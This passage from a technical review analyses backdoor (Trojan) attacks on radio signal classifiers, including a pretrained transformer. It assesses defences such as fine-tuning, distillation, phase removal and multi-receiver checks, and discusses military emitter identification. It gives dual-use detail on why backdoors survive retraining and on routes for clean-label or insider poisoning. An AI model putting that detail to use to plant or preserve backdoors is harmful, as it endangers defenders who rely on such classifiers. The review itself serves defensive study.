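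Zhao, Zhang and colleagues accept that fine-pruning removes Trojan neurons effectively, but they did not test it against their attack on pre-trained models because it can reduce the model's performance, and that performance is the reason for using a pre-trained model. This reason is questionable, because an operator who uses the model for security might accept some loss of accuracy to remove a Trojan. Salmi and Bogucka report that the papers on the wavelet trigger and on explanation-guided attacks against fingerprinting discuss fine-pruning.

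Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested fine-tuning, retraining different shares of the model's parameters on clean signals from the victim's own task. Accuracy on clean signals improved, but most triggers still caused a high rate of errors and still made the model attribute signals to several different devices. The error rate fell slightly for one model, a small version of the BERT transformer that takes I/Q samples, but only when they retrained 60% of its parameters.

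They suggest that clean signals leave the Trojan neurons inactive. The arithmetic of a common type of neuron supports this. Its output is

a = max(0, w·x + b),

where w and b are its weights and constant. If w·x + b is negative for every clean signal, the output is always 0, and a small change in w has no effect on the loss. Fine-tuning then has no reason to change w, and the neuron keeps its response to the trigger. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues also point out that their attack ties the triggers to the model's internal representations instead of to labels, which may make the connection harder to break by training with labels.

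A form of knowledge distillation, in which one network learns to imitate another, worked somewhat better. The method comes from work on images. The defender fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on unlabeled clean signals, training it to produce similar outputs for altered versions of the same signal. This copy becomes the teacher, and the suspect model then learns to reproduce its outputs.

Distillation reduced the error rate on triggered signals by about 50% on the WiSig and CORES datasets for models that use I/Q samples and contrastive pre-training (which compares altered versions of signals). But the error rate remained high in more than half of all cases, and accuracy on clean signals fell in a third. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues think the clean signals didn't activate the Trojan's neurons because they differed too much from the data used to plant it. The victim also had far less data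 than was used in the original pre-training, which may explain the lost accuracy.

Detection worked no better on these models. With STRIP, entropy barely differed between the Trojan models and the clean ones, by at most about 0.05 in either direction. An isolation forest, which splits the dataset at random and flags examples that are isolated after few splits as unusual, did not reliably flag triggered signals. On two of the five datasets, adding the trigger even reduced the share of signals flagged.

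### Randomly rotating the training signals

Some defences use properties specific to radio signals. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu tried rotating the training signals through random angles so that a fixed rotation used as a trigger would no longer stand out. At 10 dB, accuracy on clean signals fell from 80% to 52%. When the receiver also rotated the test signals at random, accuracy fell to 37%. They concluded that random rotation is not an effective defence against Trojans.

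The 37% accuracy needs checking because the attack test has two equally common classes, so guessing would give 50%. The figure would make more sense if it came from all eleven modulations in the dataset, where guessing gives 9%, but the paper doesn't specify the task or the range of angles.

A loss of this size may be avoidable. O'Shea, Roy and Clancy gave every simulated signal a random phase in their 2017 experiments, and their networks still reached accuracies of 84% to 96%. Their segments were eight times longer, so the comparison is not exact, but their results suggest that a network can learn to classify signals at any phase if it has enough data.

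Davaslioglu and Sagduyu report that the defence reduced clean accuracy, but do not report its effect on the attack success rate. Their experiment therefore does not show that the defence failed to stop the trigger. If the receiver rotated each signal by an angle drawn uniformly from the full circle, the limit on rotation triggers would apply and the trigger could not work.

### Removing the phase

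A receiver could remove the phase instead of randomising it. For example, it could give the network the products of neighbouring samples, r[n]r*[n−1], in which any constant rotation cancels.

The disadvantage is extra noise. If the signal has a power of 1 and the noise a power of σ², the noise in the product has a power of about 2σ² + σ⁴. An SNR of 10 dB falls to 6.8 dB and an SNR of 0 dB falls to −4.8 dB, so the method would suit strong signals better than weak ones. None of the Trojan studies described here tests it, but its effect on a constant rotation follows from the formula.

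Removing or randomising the phase does not stop every trigger. In the explanation-guided simulation by Salmi and Bogucka, every symbol had a random phase in both training and testing, and the added pattern still succeeded 79.4% of the time at 8 dB. The triggers that Zhao, Zhang and colleagues planted in pre-trained models also worked on spectrograms, although these were inserted after reception. Salmi and Bogucka suggest in their amplifier paper that normalising a stored dataset makes an attacker's task harder, but they do not test this.

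### Equalisation and other receiver processing

The evidence on equalisation is mostly indirect. An equaliser can remove a trigger in the known preamble, but if the same transmitter adds a trigger to the data after the preamble, the equaliser restores that trigger's shape. An operator who relies on equalisation would need to know whether the classifier receives the preamble, the data or both.

The closest thing to a test of trigger removal is a step in both of Salmi and Bogucka's simulated receivers that estimates and cancels clipping distortion. In the explanation-guided study, this step ran three times on each signal, and the attack still worked. Neither study reports the attack's success rate without the step, so the step's effect is unknown. In the amplifier study, the test equation adds the trigger after the cancellation, so the step could not have removed it.

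A receiver could also start each segment at a randomly chosen sample, which would shift a trigger away from the fixed positions where the network learned to detect it. The semantic-communication simulation by Sagduyu and colleagues suggests that this would help mainly against an attacker who had not varied the trigger's delay during training. Even without that variation, a convolutional classifier might still detect the shifted trigger.

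### Checking labels with older methods

Conventional signal statistics offer an independent check on modulation labels. For noise-free constellation points scaled to an average power of 1, the average of |x|⁴ is 1 for 8PSK and 1.32 for 16-QAM. A rotated 16-QAM signal labeled 8PSK still gives about 1.32.

The check is less certain on short segments. With 16 random 16-QAM symbols, the estimate varies by roughly 0.12 from one segment to another even without noise, and noise adds more variation. The check would still find many false labels in a dataset with strong signals. It could also run alongside the deployed network and raise an alarm when their results differ.

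Clean-label poisoning avoids the check on the training data, as Huang and colleagues claim their altered signals do. Once the network is in use, however, a conventional classifier might still recognise their triggered 8PSK signals as 8PSK when the network classifies them as BPSK. Emitter identification has no comparable check.

### Comparing several receivers

A second receiver would help most against malware that writes a trigger into received samples. If the malware has infected only one receiver, the other classifies the same transmission without the trigger, and the two labels differ. Ordinary errors also cause disagreements. If each receiver classifies 98% of clean signals correctly and their errors are independent, they could disagree on up to 4% of clean signals. At 90% accuracy, they could disagree on up to 19%.

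Comparing the labels from two receivers is less useful against a transmitted trigger, because the trigger reaches both. If both run the same Trojan network, they may well agree on the wrong label. If they ran networks trained on separate data, the attacker would have to poison both datasets.

Distance between the receivers could help defend against a third party who adds a trigger to someone else's signal. At a million samples a second, a radio signal travels about 300 metres per sample. Two receivers several hundred metres apart could therefore pick up the trigger and the signal with different relative delays, so a trigger aligned with the signal at one receiver would be misaligned at the other. The Trojan studies discussed here do not test this idea. Fingerprint classifiers also perform poorly on unfamiliar receivers, so each receiver would need suitable training data before disagreement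 between them could be treated as evidence of a trigger.

### Records of where the data came from

Investigators can use a record of who collected each signal, when and with which receiver to narrow the search for a trigger, but not to detect one. If the collector also stores a cryptographic hash (a short code that changes whenever the file changes) where the attacker cannot reach it, anyone can later check whether the samples or labels have changed. This check would expose the kind of dataset editing that the 2019 attack requires, unless the data were already poisoned when the collector computed the hash.

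Records also let the defender compare sources. The defender can train a network without one contributor's recordings, then use it to classify them. If the network repeatedly classifies examples labelled 8PSK as 16-QAM, that contributor's labels are worth checking. This should work reasonably well for modulation. For individual transmitters, the defender would need recordings of the same devices from other contributors, and differences between receivers could cause many false alarms. Clean-label poisoning would probably escape this check too.

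Salmi and Bogucka mention restoring a clean copy, but the defender must know which copy is clean. They do not test recovery, and they leave designing a physical-layer defence to future work. Once the defender has identified a source of poisoned training data, retraining from scratch without that source is more reliable than pruning or fine-tuning, because the new network never learns the trigger.

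Few users of a poisoned pre-trained model can repeat the pre-training. A digital signature can confirm who published the model and that nobody has changed the file since, but not how the publisher trained it.

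## Trojan triggers and military emitter identification

Armed forces intercept radar and radio signals to find out which ships, aircraft and missile batteries are nearby. They call this electronic support, which *Convolutional Neural Network Approach for Emitter Association using Channel Identification* (2024) describes as detecting, intercepting, identifying and locating sources of electromagnetic energy. The Trojans in published experiments respond to features of raw I/Q samples. But a conventional military receiver reduces each radar pulse to a few measurements before identifying the emitter, so it may discard the trigger along with the samples.

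### From a pulse to a name

Most radars send short pulses and listen for echoes. A receiver that intercepts these pulses measures each one and stores the results in a pulse descriptor word, which typically holds the time of arrival, carrier frequency, width, amplitude and direction. Raytheon's *Integrated Electronic Warfare System (IEWS) Advanced Development Model (ADM)* (1977), a specification written for the US Navy, already lists programs that process pulse descriptor words, manage emitter files and classify emitters. Mardia (1987) examined receivers that use such measurements to identify radars automatically in real time.

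Pulses from several radars arrive mixed together, so the receiver first has to sort them by source. For example, pulses arriving at 0, 300, 1,000, 1,200, 2,000 and 2,100 microseconds fit two radars, one sending a pulse every 1,000 microseconds and the other every 900. The pulses' frequency, width and direction help when timing alone is ambiguous.

The receiver then compares each sorted group with a library of known radars. A simple way to do this is to compute

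D² = Σ ((m_i − l_i) / σ_i)²,

where m_i is a measurement, l_i is the library's value and σ_i is the typical measurement error. For example, a receiver might measure a frequency of 9,403 MHz, a width of 1.04 microseconds and an interval of 1,001 microseconds, with typical errors of 5 MHz, 0.05 and 2 microseconds. If the library lists radar A at 9,400 MHz, 1.00 and 1,000 microseconds, D² is 1.25. For a radar B at 9,420 MHz, 1.20 and 900 microseconds, it is about 2,570, so the receiver reports radar A. A real library also has to cover radars that switch between several frequencies or intervals.

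The values in the library come from earlier interceptions. *Air Force Instruction 10-703*, an older US Air Force regulation, calls for collecting and comparing electronic intelligence in peace and war, and for keeping a worldwide database of emitter parameters. According to DVIDS, the US military's media service, the Air Force detects threat emissions, analyses their effect on its forces, reprograms its mission data files and sends the changes to the field. These files tell equipment on an aircraft which emitters to recognise.

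A match of this kind identifies a type of radar, not an individual one, because two radars of the same model have nearly the same parameters. Software-defined radars pose a further problem, described in *BladeSEI* (White, Jones and colleagues, 2026). They can change their parameters from one pulse to the next, which defeats conventional sorting, and a single platform could emulate several radars at once. Specific emitter identification might help with both problems because the hardware's distortions remain when the parameters change, but the receiver then needs the waveform itself.

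### How far deep learning has come

Public accounts of the American process describe a lot of manual work. SRC, a US defence contractor, says that programmers in laboratories around the country interpret intelligence data and code it by hand. SRC sells tools for this work, which gives it a reason to stress the labour involved, but other sources support its account. Waterman (2024), in *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*, reports that the commander of the Air Force's only Spectrum Warfare Wing went to a trade show to look for ways to automate key parts of the process. RAND's *Outsmarting Agile Adversaries in the Electromagnetic Spectrum* concludes that modern threats require much faster updates than the existing process was designed to provide. It treats equipment that learns and reprograms itself in flight as a capability that does not yet exist.

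Learned classifiers of raw waveforms seem to be at an earlier stage than other uses of machine learning in this field. *Cognitive Electronic Warfare*, from the contractor Southwest Research Institute, says that waveform-level methods have seen "far less development" and are highly sensitive to changes in environment and hardware. The institute is now working to run them on real equipment. More advanced classified systems could exist, and the sources contain little about countries other than the United States.

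*Radar Emitter Classification with Attribute-specific Recurrent Neural Networks* (2019) applies deep learning to pulse attributes rather than the raw waveform. For work on waveforms, the US Air Force Research Laboratory has produced a dataset called SIDLE. *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning* (2024) describes it as simulations of 23 radar modulations, with 99 to 10,752 samples per waveform.

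White and colleagues instead recorded twelve software radios from one production batch in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs echoes. The radios sent plain 10-microsecond pulses and chirps, which are pulses that sweep through a range of frequencies, here 40 MHz in 50 microseconds. Four receiver channels with different antennas and amplifiers recorded every pulse. The team held one session on the first day and two on the second, and warmed the transmitters on a 70 °C hot plate before the last one.

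Their best network had a macro-F1 score above 0.98 at an SNR of 25 dB. This score penalises both missed and false identifications, and 1 is perfect. At 10 dB the network scored 0.71 on the plain pulse and 0.57 on the chirp, and at 0 dB it was close to random guessing.

Even the high scores come from easy conditions. White and colleagues trained and tested on pulses from the same session and the same receiver channel, and they used the test pulses to choose which version of the network to keep. They also narrowed the transmitters' filters so the chirp would bring out differences between the radios. They collected data to test the networks across channels, days and temperatures, but have not yet run those tests. A military system would face changes in all three at once, as well as echoes and signals from other transmitters.

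### Triggers that pulse measurements remove

At the sampling rate that White and colleagues used, one receiver channel produces 240 million numbers a second. If a radar sends 1,000 pulses a second and the receiver keeps five measurements of each, only 5,000 numbers remain. Let D be the step that turns samples into measurements, x a pulse, t a trigger and f the classifier. If

D(x + t) = D(x), then f(D(x + t)) = f(D(x)).

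The classifier receives the same input with and without the trigger, so no amount of poisoning can teach it to respond.

In practice the two sets of measurements differ slightly. A trigger spread over the whole pulse, uncorrelated with it and 18 dB weaker, raises the power by 1.6%, or 0.07 dB. A receiver that records amplitude in 0.5 dB steps would usually store the same value with or without the trigger. The arrival time, width and direction would hardly change either. A constant phase rotation, the trigger used in the 2019 experiment, affects none of the five measurements.

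A trigger could survive if it changed the measurements themselves, for instance with an unusual pattern of intervals between pulses. Such a pattern would also work despite an unknown phase or gain. But the interval is one of the first things an analyst looks at, so the trigger would be much easier to notice than a weak disturbance inside a pulse.

Researchers who want to identify individual emitters have good reason to keep the samples, because hand-designed feature extraction can lose details that distinguish one emitter from another, as Xu, Hu and Jiang point out in *Semi-Global Attention and Inter-Class Multi-Constraint Enforced*. Keeping those details also keeps the trigger, so a receiver that uses waveforms instead of measurements is better at fingerprinting but more exposed to Trojans.

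### Experiments on radar

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published an experiment that planted a Trojan in a network for recognising radar emitters or radar waveforms. Researchers have tested backdoors on other radar tasks, including recognising human movements from millimetre-wave echoes and classifying ships and vehicles in radar images. *Intelligent Radar Image Recognition Countermeasures*, by Gao, Zhang and colleagues, reviews attacks on radar image recognition more generally. In all of this work the network interprets echoes of the defender's own radar. An attacker would have to change the scene or the images, not an enemy radar's signal, so the success rates do not carry over to recognising emitters or waveforms.

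*Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) extrapolates from experiments on sound to radio emitters. It argues that rare classes are especially vulnerable and that a rare emitter may account for less than 1% of the training recordings. Suppose a library has 10,000 recordings, 50 of them from one radar. If the network stopped recognising that radar, its overall accuracy would fall by at most half a percentage point.

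The same shortage makes a proper Trojan hard to plant. If an attacker added a trigger to 40 of the 50 recordings and changed their labels, only ten correct examples would remain, and the network would probably misclassify the radar with or without the trigger. *Poisoned Acoustics* predicts this outcome, in which a backdoor turns into plain mislabelling, but did not test it on radio signals. A defender would therefore need to check accuracy for each emitter separately, because the loss would be hard to see in the overall figure.

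Radar may suit a Trojan better than communication signals do in one respect. A radar often repeats the same pulse, so a network can learn the clean waveform, as it can with a fixed preamble. The plain pulse in the White dataset is 1,200 samples long. If a trigger covered all of it at 18 dB below the signal, and the SNR were 0 dB, an ideal detector that knew the clean pulse would raise the trigger to

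−18 + 30.8 − 0 = 12.8 dB

relative to the noise. It could catch about 99.9% of triggered pulses with 0.1% false alarms, at an SNR where the network of White and colleagues could barely tell the emitters apart. This is an upper limit for a detector that also knows the phase and the channel. It does suggest that weak triggers on repeated pulses deserve a test, and the public recordings would allow one.

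### Publicly funded defence research

The US Army Research Office funded the first Trojan experiment on signal classifiers under contract W911NF-17-C-0090. Davaslioglu and Sagduyu, then at the company Intelligent Automation, state that their paper does not necessarily reflect the government's position. Their example is a security system that permits one modulation and rejects all others. The funding shows military interest in attacks on signal classifiers, but the experiment did not test emitter identification. The TrojAI programme of IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, has funded work on detecting Trojans in trained networks.

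Chinese military institutions also publish in this area. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2023) review adversarial examples against modulation recognition in *信号调制识别的对抗样本攻防技术研究进展*. Most of the team works at the Army Engineering University, and one member is at an institute of CETC, the state-owned defence electronics group. *认知电子战智能攻防研究*, a review of attack and defence in "cognitive" electronic warfare (systems that learn and adapt), treats data poisoning, backdoors and adversarial examples as ways for an enemy to attack such systems.

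Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory helped fund the White dataset. The project aims to make identification reliable, and its paper does not discuss poisoning.

### The case that the threat is serious

An adversary controls its own transmitters, so it can add a trigger to a signal before sending it and avoid the timing problems a third party would face. Salmi and Bogucka have simulated such a transmitted trigger with some success.

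The defender also has to build its library of enemy radars largely from signals the enemy sends, and the enemy decides what to send in peacetime. In most civilian settings, by contrast, an operator can buy the devices and record their signals in a laboratory.

Outsiders can corrupt a classifier's training data by radio, at least in simulation. *Adversarial Deep Learning for Over-the-Air Spectrum Poisoning Attacks* (2019) describes a transmitter that retrains its classifier on what it senses. An adversary jams the sensing periods, so the transmitter collects wrong data and its updated classifier gets worse. Liu, Zhang and colleagues also combine jamming with poisoning in *Attacking Spectrum Sensing With Adversarial Deep Learning*. Both attacks reduce general performance and plant no hidden rule.

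A Trojan also requires triggered training signals to carry the label the attacker wants, and a warship radar that transmits the trigger does not meet this requirement if an analyst labels it correctly. However, the adversary may also operate emitters of the class it wants to imitate. If one of those transmitted the trigger, its correct label would be the one the attacker wants. This would be clean-label poisoning without access to any file. As in other clean-label attacks, the network could learn the class with little reliance on the trigger. No published experiment has tested this attack.

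Insiders would have an easier task. SRC's *Intel Analysis & Production* describes the company as a significant contributor to reprogramming data, and SwRI has trained algorithms that help Air Force systems separate friendly from hostile signals. A U.S. Air Force manual assigns parts of the reprogramming process to several centres and data producers. Each transfer gives someone a chance to alter samples, labels or weights. None of these sources reports tampering, but RAND reports that Air Combat Command commissioned a project in fiscal year 2021 on improving both the speed and the security of reprogramming.

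### The case that it is limited

An attacker usually doesn't know which receiver will pick up the signal or how it processes the samples. Fingerprint classifiers often perform badly on unfamiliar receivers, and a trigger may also work poorly on them. The attacker also doesn't know when the model will next be retrained. If the defender replaces the model or removes the poisoned recordings, the Trojan may disappear while the attacker still relies on it.

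The attacker gets almost no feedback on whether the Trojan worked. A researcher can count the labels a classifier assigns to thousands of test signals, but an attacker sees only how the other side behaves. If a ship transmitting the trigger passes unchallenged, the Trojan may have worked, the receiver may have missed the signal, or a commander may have decided to do nothing.

Testing the trigger in advance would help, but each test or use gives the defender a recording. If the defender later learns the ship's true identity, its analysts can compare the recording with earlier ones, find the trigger and retrain the network. An attacker has to choose between testing the Trojan, which may expose it, and saving it untested for a moment when a failure would do the most harm.

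Analysts who interpret signals by hand are another obstacle, because they can check for false labels in the training data by comparing each label with the pulse measurements, the location and earlier reports. Automation could weaken this protection. If analysts accept a classifier's suggestions with little review, its mistakes can enter the library and become training data for the next classifier.

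Other sensors limit the damage even when the trigger works. Suppose radar tracks and camera images make it 100 times more likely that a ship is a warship than a fishing boat, but the emitter classifier reports a fishing boat. Assume that it gives this label to 95% of fishing boats and, in the operator's experience, to 2% of warships. The label is then 47.5 times more likely for a fishing boat than for a warship, so the odds that the ship is a warship fall from 100:1 to about 2:1. With these invented figures, the Trojan creates doubt but does not reverse the conclusion. It would do far more damage if the intercepted signal were the only evidence, for example beyond the range of the defender's other sensors.

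### Voting over eleven segments

A receiver need not decide on a single pulse or segment. It can classify several and report the label that wins a majority. With 11 segments, the attacker needs at least six of them to receive the target label. If the trigger works on each segment with probability p, independently of the others, the attack wins the vote with probability

P = Σ_{k=6}^{11} C(11, k) p^k (1 − p)^(11−k),

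where C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose k segments out of 11.

| Success per segment | Success in the vote, independent segments | Success in the vote, same result for every segment |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98.8% | 80% |
| 40% | 24.7% | 40% |

Voting thus raises an attacker's success rate when the trigger usually works and lowers it when the trigger usually fails. The two rates correspond to results from the explanation-guided simulation, in which Salmi and Bogucka's own trigger succeeded about 80% of the time at 8 dB and the random-location trigger about 40% at −4 dB.

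The last column shows what happens if all the segments have the same outcome. Consecutive segments reach the same receiver through much the same channel, so an echo that cancels the trigger in one segment will probably cancel it in the next. The extra votes then add little new information.

Most real cases would lie between the two columns. Suppose the trigger works on 95% of segments in three quarters of channels and on 35% in the remaining quarter. Its average success rate per segment is 80%. It succeeds in nearly every vote in the good channels but only 15% of votes in the bad ones, which comes to 79% of all votes. The published success rates are averages over many test signals and do not show this variation between channels.

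How much the channel changes during a vote depends on movement. Eleven pulses sent at a rate of 1,000 a second take 10 milliseconds. An object moving at walking pace covers about 1.5 cm in that time, an eighth of the wavelength at 2.45 GHz, so the echoes hardly change. An aircraft flying at 250 metres a second covers 2.5 metres, and the echoes may change from pulse to pulse. The receiver's filters and sampling stay the same in both cases, so even the segments from the aircraft would not be fully independent.

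If the receiver takes a vote and reports the most common label instead of requiring a majority, a trigger that works 40% of the time could make the attacker's label win whenever the other votes are spread over several classes.

### Imitation, changed waveforms and silence

An adversary trying to avoid recognition has older methods that don't require access to training data. RAND compares the vulnerability of military AI to the electronic warfare of the Second World War, when both sides kept developing new radio and radar systems and ways to counter them. Armed forces used those systems even though they knew an enemy could defeat them.

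An emitter that imitates another radar's frequency, pulse width and pulse interval can mislead a receiver that compares these measurements with a library, and a software-defined radar can change all three easily. Fingerprinting makes imitation harder because the imitator must also reproduce the target's hardware flaws. Albousayri and Hamdaoui reproduced such flaws over real radio links with Bluetooth devices, but it is unclear how well their method would work for a high-power radar.

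Changing the waveform is another option. *Radar transmitting signal generation method for modulation recognition network stealth* proposes radar signals designed to make a deep recognition network predict the wrong modulation. *Automatic Modulation Recognition Method via Conceal-Truth-While-Showing-Fake Strategy* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same general idea to communications, to protect them from interception. *Adaptive LPD Radar Waveform Design with Generative Deep Learning* aims to make the waveform hard to detect by generating signals that resemble the radio background. Operators could also leave some radar modes unused until a war begins, so that no library contains them.

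No classifier can identify a silent emitter by its signal, but staying silent means the emitter's operator cannot use the radar or radio link.

| Method | Access to training | Likely result if it works | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trojan | Needed, or influence over what the defender collects | A false identity, ideally one the attacker chose | May fail without the attacker noticing |
| Imitation | Not needed | The identity of the imitated emitter | Requires good recordings of that emitter |
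| Changed waveform | Not needed | A wrong type, "unknown" or no detection | May make the radar or link perform worse |
| Silence | Not needed | No identification from the signal | The emitter cannot do its job |

For most purposes the other three methods look more practical, because the adversary can prepare them alone. A Trojan would have an advantage if a radar needed a particular false identity while working in its normal mode. Even then, it would help only against receivers that classify the waveform. A receiver that also checks the pulse measurements against a library could recognise the normal mode, which would contradict the classifier's result.

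### Known cases

No case of a Trojan in a fielded emitter identification system is publicly known. In a memorandum on data poisoning, INSS (2026), an Israeli institute for national security studies, lists four prominent cases, none of which involves radio signals: Microsoft's Tay chatbot, attacks on Wikipedia and the LAION image collection, the Pravda propaganda network, and a study on doses of the drug warfarin.

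The lack of public cases is weak evidence that no attacks have occurred, because both attacker and victim would have reasons to keep one secret. The victim might also not recognise an attack, since a successful Trojan would leave a wrong label in the records that looks like an ordinary error, and classifiers make many such errors on weak signals even without a Trojan.
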